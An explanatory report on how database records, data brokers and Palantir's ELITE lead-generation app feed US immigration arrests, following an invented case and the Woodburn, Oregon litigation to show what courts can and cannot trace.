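# Tracing people and decisions when AI tools guide immigration and police enforcement

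## How a database record leads to an arrest and a court case

Immigration officers in the United States have long found people through tips, jail rosters and patrols. They now also use software that combines government files with records sold by private companies and suggests names, addresses, vehicles and places to pursue. Most of these officers work for two agencies within the Department of Homeland Security (DHS). Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE) arrests, detains and deports people inside the country. U.S. Customs and Border Protection (CBP), which includes the Border Patrol, guards the borders and ports of entry, but in 2025 and 2026 its agents also made arrests in Los Angeles, Sacramento and Washington, D.C.

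After one of these arrests, the lawyer needs to find out where the client is and why officers made the arrest. Traceability of the person means that family, counsel and a court can learn where the government is holding someone, and which agency has custody, in time to act. Traceability of the decision means that a court can reconstruct which data, software output and human judgment led to a stop, arrest or detention. A case can have one without the other. ICE may list a detainee's location correctly while nobody can explain why officers stopped his truck, or officers may write a careful arrest report that does little to help a client who is already on a plane.

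### From an electricity bill to a lead

A database record leads to a court case in six stages: data collection, record matching, the lead, the stop and arrest, custody and transfer, and court review. An invented case shows the record each stage could leave. Tomás Aguilar, a roofer from Guatemala, crossed the border without inspection in 2018. He rents an apartment in a city far from the border with his wife and their daughter, a U.S. citizen.

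Aguilar has opened an electricity account, registered a truck and put his address on his daughter's Medicaid forms. The utility, the state motor vehicle office and the state Medicaid agency each hold a dated entry. Data brokers, companies that compile personal records from many sources and sell access to them, may hold copies. Provenance is the record of where a piece of data came from and how it reached the user. It is strong for the original entries and weakens with every resale unless somebody writes the steps down.

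Software then compares names, birth dates and addresses across the files and joins the entries that seem to belong to one person. In this case, it wrongly attaches Aguilar's apartment to the file of another Tomás Aguilar, whom an immigration judge ordered deported in 2014. A useful record would list the entries joined, the fields that matched and the date. The agency, or the contractor that runs the system, would hold this record, and Aguilar would have no reason to know it exists.

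Federal law provides for notice at this stage in at least some cases. In *From Records to Raids*, Engelberg-Nolan, Haberman and Brosnan (2026) examine ELITE, the tool that the software company Palantir built to show ICE likely addresses. They point to the Computer Matching and Privacy Protection Act, which requires agencies running a covered "matching program" to notify people and let them verify the data before taking any adverse action. The agencies must also sign a formal agreement with each other. They found no public agreement and no sign that ELITE's targets had received notice, but concluded that the public record is too limited to show whether the act covers ELITE.

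An officer now opens a map and sees a marker on Aguilar's building, with a number estimating how likely the man from the 2014 case is to live there. The address is a lead, meaning a name, address, vehicle or place that software or an analyst suggests officers pursue. It is not evidence of a violation. An audit log, which automatically records who used a system, when, for what stated reason and with what result, could preserve the officer's name, the search and the number shown that morning. DHS or its contractor would hold the log. Keeping the number matters because it may change as new data arrives, and a search rerun for a judge months later may not reproduce what the officer saw.

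### The stop and the arrest

Officers looking for a particular person usually need an administrative warrant, a written authorization to arrest someone for a civil immigration violation. ICE employees, typically supervisors, sign these warrants instead of judges, CBS News reported. A January 28, 2026 memo from Todd Lyons, then acting director of ICE, requires officers to have warrants for all their targets before a targeted operation begins, according to the Immigration Policy Tracking Project's *ICE issues guidance on arrest warrants and warrantless arrests*. A May 2025 memo lets officers use an administrative warrant to force their way into a home to arrest someone with a final removal order, but two Boston-area groups sued over that policy in January 2026, according to the project's *ICE authorizes forceful entries to residences based on administrative warrants alone*.

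In the invented case, the officers have a warrant for the man from 2014. They wait outside the building, see Aguilar get into his truck and stop him. To hold him even briefly, they need reasonable suspicion, meaning specific facts, known before the stop, that suggest he is in the country illegally. In *Vasquez Perdomo v. Mullin* (2026), a case about stops in the Los Angeles area, the U.S. District Court for the Central District of California emphasized suspicion "particular to that person" and added that being Latino does not mean someone is here illegally. Supreme Court Justice Brett Kavanaugh took a somewhat more permissive view in September 2025, when the Court lifted an earlier order in the same litigation. He wrote that apparent ethnicity could be a relevant factor in combination with other information.

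The U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of California had spelled out the standard in more detail in *United Farm Workers v. Noem* (2026). It enforced an order that barred Border Patrol agents from relying only on generalizations that would cast suspicion on large groups of law-abiding people, or from treating a refusal to answer questions as sufficient by itself. According to the legal newsletter Executive Functions, an appeals panel later lifted the order because the lower court had erred in its analysis of standing, meaning whether these plaintiffs were entitled to sue for such relief.

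These definitions determine what a court needs to see. If the officers stopped Aguilar because he resembled a photograph in the 2014 file, the court needs the photograph and the match that tied the file to his address. If they stopped him because a map showed many likely targets on his block, the court needs the map, and the government has a much weaker case for suspecting him in particular.

The birth date on Aguilar's identity card does not match that of the man on the warrant. The officers ask whether he has papers, and he says he does not. They now want to arrest him without a warrant. Under section 1357(a)(2) of title 8 of the U.S. Code, *Powers of immigration officers and employees*, an officer must have "reason to believe" both that the person is in the United States in violation of immigration law and that he is likely to escape before a warrant can be obtained. Courts interpret "reason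 to believe" as probable cause, as does Homeland Security Investigations (2023), a branch of ICE, in its training slides. Probable cause is a higher standard than reasonable suspicion and requires facts that would lead a reasonable officer to think something is probably true.

Most of the recent litigation is about the escape condition. Lyons's memo defines a person as likely to escape if he is unlikely to be at the scene, or at "another clearly identifiable location", once a warrant arrives. The memo justifies this narrow test on the grounds that officers decide on the spot, often with little information about who someone is and no way to check what he tells them. In *Escobar Molina v. U.S. Department of Homeland Security* (2026), Judge Beryl Howell of the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia rejected ICE's approach for arrests in Washington. She held that ICE had reduced the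 question to whether a person would stay put, and had failed to tell officers to consider ties to the community. An older DHS policy statement lists such ties, including family, home and employment, among the relevant factors, and warns that unlawful presence alone is not enough.

A software lead can weaken the government's case here. If officers went to a building because a system rated someone likely to live there, the agency had at least some evidence of where to find that person the next day with a warrant. Aguilar's lawyer would therefore want the lead, and would also want to know whether the system held Aguilar's own correct file at the same address.

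Officers record the facts of an immigration arrest on Form I-213, a Homeland Security form that later serves as evidence in deportation proceedings. For warrantless arrests, the DHS policy statement requires the narrative to include six things, among them the location, any known community ties and the particular facts that made escape likely. The lead that brought the officers there is not one of them. In the Sacramento case behind the Eastern District of California ruling, agents reported that they had used CBP databases to identify a man with an immigration conviction among about twenty day laborers in a Home Depot parking lot. They reported later noticing another man with a prior removal order. The judge could not tell from the form whether the agents had asked these men for identification or had recognized them from a distance.

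The government disputes that it must write any of this down. "There's no statutory requirement to document," federal attorney Daniel Mummolo told a judge in Los Angeles, according to ABC News in *Federal judge restricts warrantless immigration arrests in Southern California* (2026). The statute does not require it, but Judge Maame Ewusi-Mensah Frimpong ordered documentation anyway, reasoning that without it the government "cannot show that any arrest was proper."

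### Custody, transfer and review

After the arrest, the statute requires officers to take Aguilar "without unnecessary delay" to an immigration officer who can examine his right to remain. This first examiner works for the department that arrested him. When the arrest is for an immigration felony, the same statute requires officers to take the person to an official with power to commit people for trial, in practice a magistrate judge.

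ICE takes his fingerprints and opens or updates a file under an A-number, the identification number the government assigns to a noncitizen. Finding him then depends on booking entries and transfer orders kept by ICE and by whichever county jail or private company runs the building. These records go out of date quickly. Filiberto De Jesus Rivera-Molina, one of the men agents arrested in Sacramento on July 17, 2025, said in a sworn declaration that he was held in a cell in Stockton and for three days in a downtown Sacramento jail, and that by July 21 he had arrived at the Imperial Regional Detention Facility, hundreds of miles to the south. Such moves can also change which court has the case, because a habeas petition, which asks a federal court to review whether the government may lawfully hold someone, generally goes to the court for the district where the person is confined.

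A bond hearing, at which an immigration judge decides whether a detainee may go home while the case continues, would give someone outside DHS an early chance to ask questions, but Aguilar may not get one. The Trump administration maintains that it can detain unauthorized immigrants without bond until their cases end, even those who were already living in the country. A federal appeals court ruled on October 23, 2026 that detained immigrants have no constitutional right to a bond hearing (Miller, 2026, *Bond hearings not required for detained immigrants, court rules*). The Supreme Court has agreed to review the policy (Law360, *Justices To Review Trump's No-Bond Migrant Detention Policy*).

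Two kinds of court may then look at the arrest. An immigration judge, a Justice Department employee, decides whether Aguilar must leave the country, usually with the I-213 in the file. A federal judge can examine whether his detention is legal or, in a class action, the agency's practices. Neither court automatically receives the matching records and search logs. In the Washington case, the government initially produced an administrative record of eleven pages, and Howell's court had to issue an order to allow evidence beyond those pages.

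### Why immigration cases leave less of a trail

The government justifies lighter procedure by treating removal as a civil matter. In the U.S. Supreme Court's *INS v. Lopez-Mendoza* (1984), Justice Sandra Day O'Connor described deportation as a "purely civil action" that decides whether a person may remain and does not punish them for having come. Congress and the courts have built a simpler process on that basis, which helps a system that handles very large numbers of cases. But the simpler process also removes most of the points at which a criminal case would require the disclosure of records.

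Criminal defendants who cannot afford a lawyer get one at public expense, but people in removal proceedings have no general right to an appointed lawyer. They may hire one, but many have no lawyer to ask how the officers chose the address. In criminal cases, prosecutors must disclose important evidence to the defense, including evidence that helps the accused. Immigration court has no comparable discovery, so lawyers there request records under the Freedom of Information Act and wait, or try to persuade the judge to issue a subpoena.

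Criminal and immigration courts also treat unlawfully obtained evidence differently, and this is probably the most important difference for leads. In criminal court, the exclusionary rule lets a defendant ask the judge to throw out evidence from an illegal stop, and the officer may then have to explain under oath why the stop happened. Adan Lopez-Mendoza had no such remedy in immigration court. Immigration agents arrested him without a warrant in 1976 at a transmission repair shop in San Mateo, California, and used his answers to fill in an I-213. The immigration judge declined to decide whether the arrest was legal because it made no difference to whether he could be deported.

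The Supreme Court agreed, by five votes to four. It reasoned that excluding evidence would deter few violations, because more than 97.7 percent of those arrested accepted voluntary departure without a formal hearing and the immigration service had its own scheme for preventing and punishing violations by its officers. It also saw serious drawbacks, because judges would have to release people whose presence was a continuing violation, and a deliberately simple hearing would become complicated. Later courts have allowed evidence to be excluded only where the violation is so egregious that it offends fundamental fairness, as the Ninth Circuit put it in *Brillantes v. INS* (1997).

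The argument about internal discipline depends on the agency being able to find out afterward what its officers did and why, which is hard if nobody kept a record of the lead. The ruling also limits what Aguilar could gain by proving the mismatch. The government often has to establish only identity and foreign birth or nationality, and Aguilar must then prove the time, place and manner of his entry. Identity itself can never be suppressed. An error that led to the arrest may therefore not affect the outcome of the removal case.

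The Privacy Act of 1974 gives individuals the right to see and correct federal records about themselves, but it defines an "individual" as a citizen or lawful permanent resident. That definition covers Aguilar's daughter but not Aguilar. The notice rule for matching programs has the same limit because Congress enacted it as an amendment to the Privacy Act.

### What due process asks for

The Fifth Amendment forbids the federal government to deprive any person of liberty without due process of law, and the Supreme Court has long applied it to noncitizens inside the country. The core requirements are notice of what the government alleges, a chance to answer, and a neutral decision-maker. How much procedure is required depends on the case, and courts commonly use the balancing test from *Mathews v. Eldridge*, a 1976 Supreme Court decision about disability benefits. A judge considers how much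 the person stands to lose, how likely the existing procedure is to produce a mistake, and how much an additional safeguard would reduce that risk, then weighs these against the government's interest, including the cost and delay of the safeguard.

Aguilar faces a severe loss, and he cannot address the risk of a bad match if nobody tells him there was a match. Showing his lawyer the lead would be a small burden if the system already logs it. The burden would be greater if disclosure exposed investigative methods or if officers had to reconstruct the search by hand, and the government could reasonably raise both objections.

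The *Mathews* test does not reliably favor more procedure, though it did in *Make the Road New York v. Noem* (2025). The case concerned expedited removal, in which an immigration officer orders deportation with a supervisor's approval and no hearing before an immigration judge. In January 2025, DHS had extended this process to people anywhere in the country who had entered without permission and could not show two years of continuous presence. In August, a judge of the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia found a substantial risk of error, partly in how officers determined those two years, and blocked the expansion.

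On appeal, the Justice Department argued that due process is not guaranteed in fast-track deportation, News From The States reported. In *Make the Road New York v. Mullin* (2026), the D.C. Circuit held that the expansion likely did not violate due process and vacated the lower court's stay. Judge Robert Wilkins dissented on that point, objecting that officers could deport people without their "even being asked how long they have been in the country," as quoted in The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026). The expansion took effect after a further order on July 17, according to the American Immigration Lawyers Association's *D.C. Circuit Allows Expansion of Expedited Removal* (2026). Ten days later, Make the Road New York, the advocacy group that brought the case, filed its *Appellee's Petition for Rehearing En Banc* (2026), asking the full court to reconsider.

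Aguilar has lived in the country since 2018, so expedited removal should not apply to him. But he must satisfy an immigration officer of this, possibly within days and from a detention center. His electricity account and truck registration would be good evidence, and the government may already have both in the system that led officers to his building. If the officer is not persuaded and issues the order, a habeas court may ask only whether he is a noncitizen, whether the order exists, and whether he is a permanent resident, refugee or asylee. The court's review does not cover why officers stopped his truck.

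## Palantir's ELITE map and the Woodburn arrests

Outside expedited removal, a habeas court can ask why officers made a stop, and a federal judge in Oregon did so in 2025. On October 30, immigration officers in Woodburn, a town where many farmworkers live, pulled a 45-year-old woman from a van. Her lawyers filed a habeas petition the same day under her initials, M-J-M-A-. The next day, Judge Mustafa Kasubhai ordered the officers involved and anyone else who knew the basis for her detention to appear in person and testify, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's docket for *M-J-M-A v. Wamsley*.

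One of those officers, whom the court identified only as J.B., described an app called ELITE (Enhanced Leads Identification & Targeting for Enforcement). This may have been the first time ICE disclosed its use of the app in court, according to Biometric Update's *ICE surveillance app comes under scrutiny in Oregon court fight*. The testimony makes Woodburn the best-documented example of how officers went from using the software to making an arrest, though the account has gaps.

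### What an officer sees

The most detailed public description of ELITE comes from a leaked user guide. 404 Media was the first to report on the guide's contents, in *‘ELITE’* in January 2026, and published a retyped copy about two weeks later in *Here is the User Guide for ELITE*.

Officers open a tab named "Geospatial Lead Sourcing" to see a map of people whom ICE may want to detain. They can filter the map by biographical details and ID numbers, location, operation or criminality, then select people one at a time or draw a shape on the map to select those inside it. They can also search by name, date of birth or A-number, for up to 50 people at once. Officers can export lists of targets and view a heat map, according to the Immigration Policy Tracking Project's summary of the guide. Supervisors approve the selections before officers go out.

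An officer who searches by name already has a person in mind and wants to know where he lives. If the officer instead draws a shape on the map, the search returns a list of people, and the officer may not have heard of any of them before. Searching by area is harder to reconcile with the rule that suspicion must be particular to the person.

Selecting someone on the map brings up a dossier with a name, photograph, A-number, date of birth and full address. The dossier also gives the source of the address and an address confidence score from 0 to 100 for how likely the person is to live there. The guide's examples are 98.95 and 77.25. The score depends on where the address came from and how recent it is. Sources include U.S. Citizenship and Immigration Services, the Department of Health and Human Services and CLEAR, which is probably the product of that name from the data broker Thomson Reuters.

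A score with two decimal places, such as 98.95, suggests more precision than anyone outside ICE can confirm. Neither ICE nor Palantir has shown publicly that people with that score live at the listed address about 99 times in 100. ICE evidently does not treat the data as settled, since it also pays private investigators and bounty hunters to help verify addresses, as 404 Media reported. J.B. testified that the app gives a probability and that "there's no such thing as 100 percent." The guide instructs officers to confirm that each target is removable before acting.

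Unlike ELITE's other filters, "Special Operations" shows groups of people whom ICE leadership has chosen in advance, and officers are supposed to check with leadership about when to use it. According to the Immigration Policy Tracking Project, officers may need to turn off some of ELITE's normal safeguards during these operations. A lawyer reconstructing an arrest would therefore need to know which safeguards were on that day, as well as what the map showed.

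### Where ELITE fits among Palantir's contracts

Palantir has run ICE's Investigative Case Management system since 2014, according to *All the Ways Palantir is Assisting Trump’s Abusive Removal Campaign* (Feng and Stanley, 2026), written for the American Civil Liberties Union. Agents use the system to keep case files and search records from other agencies, including the FBI and the Drug Enforcement Administration. For years, Palantir's work for ICE centered on criminal investigations, then moved into deportation during the second Trump administration.

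In April 2025, ICE agreed to pay Palantir $30 million to add ImmigrationOS to the case-management system. ImmigrationOS is meant to help ICE choose and apprehend people for removal, track those who leave on their own, and manage the logistics of deportation. Palantir was due to deliver a prototype on September 25, 2025. By March 2026, the combined contract had grown to more than $145 million and ran through September 2027.

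ELITE's place in Palantir's contracts is less clear. 404 Media found its full name in a $29.9 million addendum to a Palantir contract, under which the company would "continue configuration and engineering services" from September 2025. But DHS says ELITE began operating on June 7, 2025, so ICE was apparently using it before either that addendum or the ImmigrationOS prototype. Engelberg-Nolan and colleagues found that the functions of ELITE and ImmigrationOS overlap substantially, and concluded that the contractual relationship between them remains unresolved.

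The contracts matter for tracing decisions because they should show what ICE asked Palantir to build. A statement of work for a tool that cleans up addresses would look different from one for a tool that selects targets. ICE awarded ImmigrationOS without competitive bidding, saying the work was urgent and only Palantir could deliver it. Engelberg-Nolan and colleagues think the agency could defend that choice by citing Palantir's long experience with ICE's systems, but they warn that this reasoning could let one past purchase justify every later one.

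ICE is still expanding its use of Palantir's software. *ICE to Pay LexisNexis Millions for Data to Feed to Palantir* (Cox, 2026), published in August, describes records showing that the agency wants to put the data broker's information into a Palantir system. In October, ICE canceled plans to rebid its visa-vetting system and chose to move that work to Palantir's Foundry platform, according to *ICE scraps visa vetting system recompete in favor of Palantir Foundry* (Kimery, 2026).

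### The operation on October 30

The officers went to an apartment complex in Woodburn after receiving what testimony called "intelligence" from ICE's Portland field office. J.B. suggested that the team had used ELITE to generate leads for the operation, and explained that if a house has one pin and a 10 percent chance that the person lives there, officers will go somewhere denser. Another agent testified that his team had verbal orders to aim for eight arrests a day, which would make dense areas even more attractive. Biometric Update's *ICE using data and probability to decide where to detain* describes the result as "neighborhood-scale deployment" that sacrifices certainty about any one address.

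The team waited outside in three unmarked SUVs. In a group text thread, one officer called the area "target rich." J.B. explained that officers had run several license plates there and found vehicles registered to people with "either a criminal or immigration nexus." The team may have gone to Woodburn because of ELITE, but the "target rich" description was based on these plate checks, not on ELITE's map.

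Officers relayed random plate numbers to a colleague, who checked a database for links to possible targets. They saw a man get into a white van, ran its plate and concluded that the registered owner was on a target list. The published accounts do not show who made that list or whether it came from ELITE. The officers followed the van and stopped it before identifying the driver.

Officers broke the driver's window and pulled M-J-M-A- out. They did not know who she was, and a face-recognition search on one officer's phone produced only possible matches. Her lawyers say authorities arrested her and more than 30 other people in a "dragnet," 404 Media reported. ICE took her to a detention center in Tacoma, Washington, the same day but released her by November 3, after her lawyers asked for a temporary restraining order.

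The team later said it had suspected smuggling or trafficking. Kasubhai called those claims unfounded and pretextual. In his view, the evidence showed that officers had targeted Woodburn and similar towns because many agricultural workers lived there.

### What the court found about the leads

In an opinion on February 27, 2026, Kasubhai wrote that officers had been "casting dragnets" over Oregon towns. He found a pattern of warrantless arrests in which officers had not assessed whether each person was likely to escape, and he barred ICE from continuing the practice in Oregon while the case proceeded. He also required ICE to report regularly on its warrantless arrests there.

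He took particular interest in the phrase "immigration nexus." According to testimony, it could mean little more than past contact with immigration authorities, and it could cover people who had immigrated lawfully and later become citizens. Having a nexus therefore does not by itself make someone removable.

Kasubhai also highlighted testimony that leads from ELITE were, "generally speaking," "not accurate," and warned that the underlying data could point agents toward people who were in the country lawfully. The testimony is significant because it came from the government's side under oath, but it gives an impression, not an error rate. The published accounts also do not make clear whether the leads had wrong addresses, wrong people or both. An outdated address can send officers to a stranger's door, while a lead with the correct address can still send them to a naturalized citizen they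 have no authority to arrest.

In this preliminary ruling, Kasubhai decided that the plaintiffs were likely to win, but he had not yet reached a final judgment. Because the ruling concerned the arrests, ICE may still use ELITE in Oregon, but before any warrantless arrest, the arresting officer must separately decide that there is probable cause to think the person will escape. At the hearing, government lawyers argued that Lyons's January memo had already solved the problem by telling officers to make and document that assessment. Kasubhai doubted that the memo matched what officers had been doing. The government appealed on April 6, 2026.

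### Why a high address score is not probable cause

A high score can make a lead look much stronger than it is, because it bears on only one of several uncertainties. In an invented example, ELITE lists a man at an apartment with a score of 95. At 5:30 one morning, officers see someone drive away from the building in a van registered to him, and they want to arrest the driver without a warrant.

Suppose, generously, that a score of 95 means a 95 percent chance that the man lives there. People in the building share vehicles to get to work, so the chance that he is driving is 60 percent. The file contains only a past application to the immigration service, and the chance that he is removable is 80 percent. He has a job, a lease and two children in school, so the chance that he would disappear before officers could get a warrant is 30 percent.

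| Question | Chance, if the answers above are all yes | Chance that everything so far is true |
|---|---|---|
| Does he live here? | 95% | 95% |
| Is he the driver? | 60% | 57% |
| Is he removable? | 80% | 46% |
| Is he likely to escape before a warrant arrives? | 30% | 14% |

Each percentage assumes that the earlier answers are yes, so multiplying them is valid even though the questions are related. The final chance is about 14 percent. Raising the address score from 95 to 100 would barely change it, to a little over 14 percent. Confirming that the driver was the man in the file would help far more, increasing the chance that officers had stopped a removable person from 46 percent to 80 percent. The driver could also be some other removable person, but nothing in the lead would give officers reason to think so.

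The arithmetic simplifies the law. Courts have not set a percentage for probable cause, and the statute treats unlawful presence and likely escape as separate conditions. A government lawyer could fairly object that nobody has to multiply the two probabilities. The officers in the example would then have a 46 percent probability of unlawful presence and a 30 percent probability of escape. The case for escape is weak however good the map is, and a reliable address weakens it further.

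The government has a better argument about the stop, which requires only reasonable suspicion. In *Kansas v. Glover* (2020), the Supreme Court allowed a sheriff's deputy to pull over a truck because its registered owner had a revoked license, even though the deputy had not checked who was driving. An officer can reasonably assume that the owner is driving unless there is information to the contrary, and officers in Woodburn could make a similar assumption about the van. But that assumption justifies the stop only if the target list gives good reason to suspect the owner, and it gives officers no reason to arrest the passengers. The revoked license in *Glover* was a reason to think that the driver was breaking the law, whereas a list entry based on an "immigration nexus" might mean only that the owner was once an immigrant.

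### DHS's account and the officers' account

*Enhanced Lead Identification and Targeting*, an entry in DHS's 2025 inventory of its AI systems, describes a much more modest tool. Officers struggle to get addresses out of rap sheets and warrants, so a commercial language model extracts them. DHS says that ELITE's outputs are "limited to normalized address data," meaning addresses in a standard format, and are not a "principal basis" for decisions that significantly affect people. It also says that officers check the results and make the decisions. On these grounds, the department kept ELITE out of the federal "high-impact" category, which carries stricter safeguards.

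The entry is somewhat inconsistent, because elsewhere DHS describes the outputs as "enriched leads," which officers review, share between offices and use to coordinate enforcement operations. That description is closer to J.B.'s account of an app resembling Google Maps that shows how many people in an area might be of interest and how likely they are to be there. Feng and Stanley concluded that the inventory appears to significantly understate the product's scope and power.

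The two accounts may describe different parts of the same app. DHS wrote its entry for an AI inventory, and the only AI the entry describes is a language model that reads addresses. The map, the filters and perhaps the confidence score could be ordinary software built around that model. If so, DHS's description may be accurate about the language model but leave out most of what an officer sees.

The phrase "principal basis" is also open to dispute. ICE could argue, consistent with the Woodburn testimony, that ELITE only suggested where to go and that officers decided whom to arrest after checking plates and watching the parking lot. But if the team would not have been at the complex without the map, ELITE had a significant effect on everyone who left for work that morning, including people who were not on the map.

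A log of searches made before the operation could settle the question for Woodburn. It would need to record who in the Portland office used ELITE and when, which filters they applied, and whether they typed a name or drew a shape. It would also need to include the people returned, with the score, source and date for each address, any list the user exported, and the name of the supervisor who approved it. If the log showed that someone had drawn a shape around the apartment complex on October 28 and exported the names inside it, DHS's account would be very hard to defend. If it showed that an officer had started from a named person's case file and opened ELITE only to check his address, DHS would have a much better argument.

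An auditor would need the same information from many operations to learn how ICE generally uses ELITE. The most useful figures would be the share of operations that began with a place instead of a name, and the share of people arrested who had been on a list beforehand. DHS's inventory entry describes human review of ELITE's results, but it doesn't describe a log that an outsider could use to check whether the review took place.

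M-J-M-A-'s lawyers did get some records. At a hearing on January 22, 2026, they asked for nine categories of documents, and the government objected that the requests were irrelevant or too burdensome. Kasubhai ordered ICE to hand over most of the material within 30 days but narrowed several requests. He limited some to messages from members of "Arrest Team 7," and for two of them he cut the period from seven days to three, October 29 to 31. The docket's summary of the order does not mention ELITE search logs. The order might well not cover any ELITE search that an analyst in the field office made earlier that week.

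### Who can use ELITE, and who can find out about it

Five ICE officials told The Intercept that every ICE deportation officer gets a phone with ELITE already installed (Loftus, 2026, *ICE Gave New Hires Access to Restricted Info on Palantir App*). ICE had added more than 12,000 employees in a rushed hiring campaign, and some began work before the agency had finished their background checks. One officer hired during that campaign said ELITE was among the first apps new officers received and that "you can access it without full background clearance." The five officials said that, as of September 2026, officers with incomplete checks were still working in all their regions, including some hired nearly a year earlier.

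The five officials spoke anonymously, and DHS and Palantir did not respond to requests for comment. But the officials work in different parts of the country, so they are less likely to have been describing one badly run office. Mary Ellen Callahan, a former senior DHS official, told The Intercept that such access lets unvetted people misuse the data, and that ELITE had not gone through the department's usual privacy process. DHS had not published a privacy impact assessment for the app, a document that would normally describe what data a system holds, who can see it and how the agency monitors its use.

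Feng and Stanley report that Palantir's chief executive has defended the company's products by saying they ensure "the state and its agents can see only what ought to be seen." Software can enforce such limits, but ICE decides who gets an account. If the officials are right, ICE gave accounts to people before deciding whether they were suitable for the job.

The advocacy group Just Futures Law requested records under the Freedom of Information Act and then sued ICE and DHS, according to 404 Media's *Immigrant Rights Lawyers File Lawsuit Over Palantir’s ELITE*. The group wants the Palantir contracts, unredacted messages between ICE and the company, data-sharing agreements with other agencies, training materials, and ICE's communications with the Department of Government Efficiency, or DOGE, which was reportedly working on a master database to track immigrants. These records could show what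 ICE ordered from Palantir and how it taught officers to use the software, but probably not why a particular officer went to a particular building, which would require the search logs.

In November 2025, at both sides' request, Kasubhai approved an order in the Oregon case that allows anyone who receives confidential material to use it only in that lawsuit. The order protects officers' names and people's private information, but it also means that a detainee in another state, arrested after a similar search, cannot simply ask M-J-M-A-'s lawyers for the confidential material they received.

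In September 2026, eight months after the user guide became public, Engelberg-Nolan and colleagues still found no public information on ELITE's precise data sources, its accuracy, how ICE trains agents to use it, or its role in arrests and removal proceedings.

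## Data brokers and the reliability of purchased records

ELITE reportedly draws partly on data brokers, as Engelberg-Nolan and colleagues note, so tracing a lead can mean tracing a purchased record.

### How a broker builds a file

A broker's file on Tomás Aguilar, the roofer in the invented case, might begin with a credit header. The header is the identifying information at the top of a credit report, such as names, birth date, Social Security number and past addresses, but not loans or payments. The broker then adds utility accounts, vehicle registrations and court records. LexisNexis's Accurint database holds Social Security numbers, addresses, vehicle registrations, utility bills and license plate sightings, according to Feet in 2 Worlds' *Surveilled and Sold*, an investigation of surveillance in Portland, Oregon.

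Phone apps send a device's location to advertising companies together with an advertising identifier, a code that marks the device. The code doesn't include a name, but someone who sees where a phone spends its nights can often work out who owns it. California's privacy agency says these identifiers effectively work as personal tracking devices, according to Project Salt Box's *To locate targets, ICE turns to the industry tracking Americans' phones*.

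The broker must also decide which entries belong to the same person. A shared Social Security number makes this fairly easy. Without one, software compares names, birth dates, addresses and phone numbers, and joins entries when enough of these match. Suppose 2,000 men in a state have the same name, and their birthdays are spread evenly over 50 years, or about 18,250 days. Of the 1,999,000 possible pairs of these men, about 110 would share a birth date by chance. If the records gave only birth years, about 40,000 pairs would match.

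Also requiring the same address would remove most of these false matches, but the software would then lose track of people when they moved. Many unauthorized immigrants have no Social Security number and little credit history, so their files probably depend more on the weaker identifiers.

The software can also identify the right person but give the wrong address. An electricity account may stay in a tenant's name after he leaves, and a parent may open one for an adult child who lives elsewhere. An analyst who finds Aguilar's address in two commercial databases may think that one confirms the other, when both got it from the same electric company.

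### What ICE buys

Feet in 2 Worlds reported that ICE has access to the Accurint Virtual Crime Center, a LexisNexis product for law enforcement, and to a linked exchange that compiles records from thousands of police agencies. The service includes jail release data, which lets officers be present when someone is released. Thomson Reuters's CLEAR includes license plate sightings that Vigilant Solutions collects.

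In 2023, the DHS inspector general found that ICE and CBP had broken privacy guidelines and federal law in their use of purchased phone location data, according to The Independent. CBP said that year that it would stop buying the data, and ICE had stopped by early 2024. Since September 2025, ICE has spent more than $2.3 million on licenses from the surveillance company Penlink, according to Newser's *Your Phone Could Lead ICE Right to You*. Members of Congress wrote to the inspector general about ICE's reported return to buying location data, Common Dreams reported.

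| What ICE pays for | What it can add to a lead | What it leaves uncertain |
|---|---|---|
| Accurint services | Addresses, vehicles, jail release dates | Whether the entries describe one person and are current |
| CLEAR | Addresses, license plate sightings | Who first supplied the address, or who was driving |
| Phone location tools | Places a phone has been | Who was carrying the phone |
| Private investigators and bounty hunters | A recent check of an address | How they recognized the person |

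### Gonzalez v. ICE

The most detailed court findings on how record errors lead to detention come from a case about government databases. Gerardo Gonzalez is a U.S. citizen, born in Los Angeles. After police arrested him on state charges in December 2012, an officer wrongly listed Mexico as his birthplace on the booking record, and the error entered a county criminal history database. An ICE agent saw the Mexican birthplace, found no record of his legal entry in two other databases, and concluded that he was removable.

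Someone born in Los Angeles would have no reason to appear in a record of entries into the country, so the missing record should have carried little weight. But no ICE agent interviewed Gonzalez. ICE sent the jail a detainer, a request to hold someone past the time he would otherwise be released so that ICE can take custody of him. When Gonzalez became eligible for bail months later, a bondsman told him that the jail would hold him anyway. He sued in June 2013, and ICE canceled the detainer within hours.

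The case became a class action about a largely automated system. When police book someone, the fingerprints go to the FBI and then to a DHS database. A match triggers a search of other databases, a contractor reviews the results and makes a recommendation, and an ICE officer decides whether to issue a detainer. ICE estimated that its center in Laguna Niguel, California, issued nearly 50,000 detainers this way in fiscal year 2019.

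Judge André Birotte Jr. of the U.S. District Court for the Central District of California held a seven-day trial in May 2019. In his *Findings of Fact and Conclusions of Law* (2019), he accepted that the fingerprint matching was very accurate. The agency was therefore usually looking at the right person's records, but those records were often wrong or out of date:

- A 2012 DHS study found that the field showing how someone had entered the country was wrong for 12 percent of the people studied in the Central Index System, a basic directory of immigration files.
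- People familiar with CLAIMS 3, which tracks benefit applications, put its error rate at close to 30 percent.
- In 2017, the DHS inspector general found that a database of arrivals and departures wrongly identified people as having overstayed their visas more than 42 percent of the time. CBP policy was to take no enforcement action on its alerts alone, but ICE used it without corroboration.

No database covers everyone born in the United States, or everyone who became a citizen through a parent. Birotte also noted that ICE lifted 771 (6 percent) of the 12,797 detainers issued between May 2015 and February 2016 because the person was a citizen or otherwise not removable, including 42 it explicitly marked as citizens. The 6 percent leaves out mistakes that nobody noticed. Birotte held that ICE was violating the Fourth Amendment, which forbids unreasonable searches and seizures, and barred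 it from issuing detainers to the class based on databases alone.

ICE appealed, and the Ninth Circuit vacated that order in *Gerardo Gonzalez v. ICE* (2020). The judges pointed out that Birotte had found fault with only six of the sixteen databases he identified. They said he had also made a legal error by treating databases as unreliable because they were not designed to establish probable cause. Most importantly, he had not measured the errors of the system as a whole. One database might fill another's gaps, and the figures on lifted detainers came from a period when ICE searched fewer databases. The judges added that Birotte might still be right that the system was unreliable. Meanwhile, ICE could resume issuing detainers based solely on databases, according to the Immigrant Legal Resource Center's guide *Explaining the Gonzalez v. ICE Litigation Against ICE Detainers* (2021).

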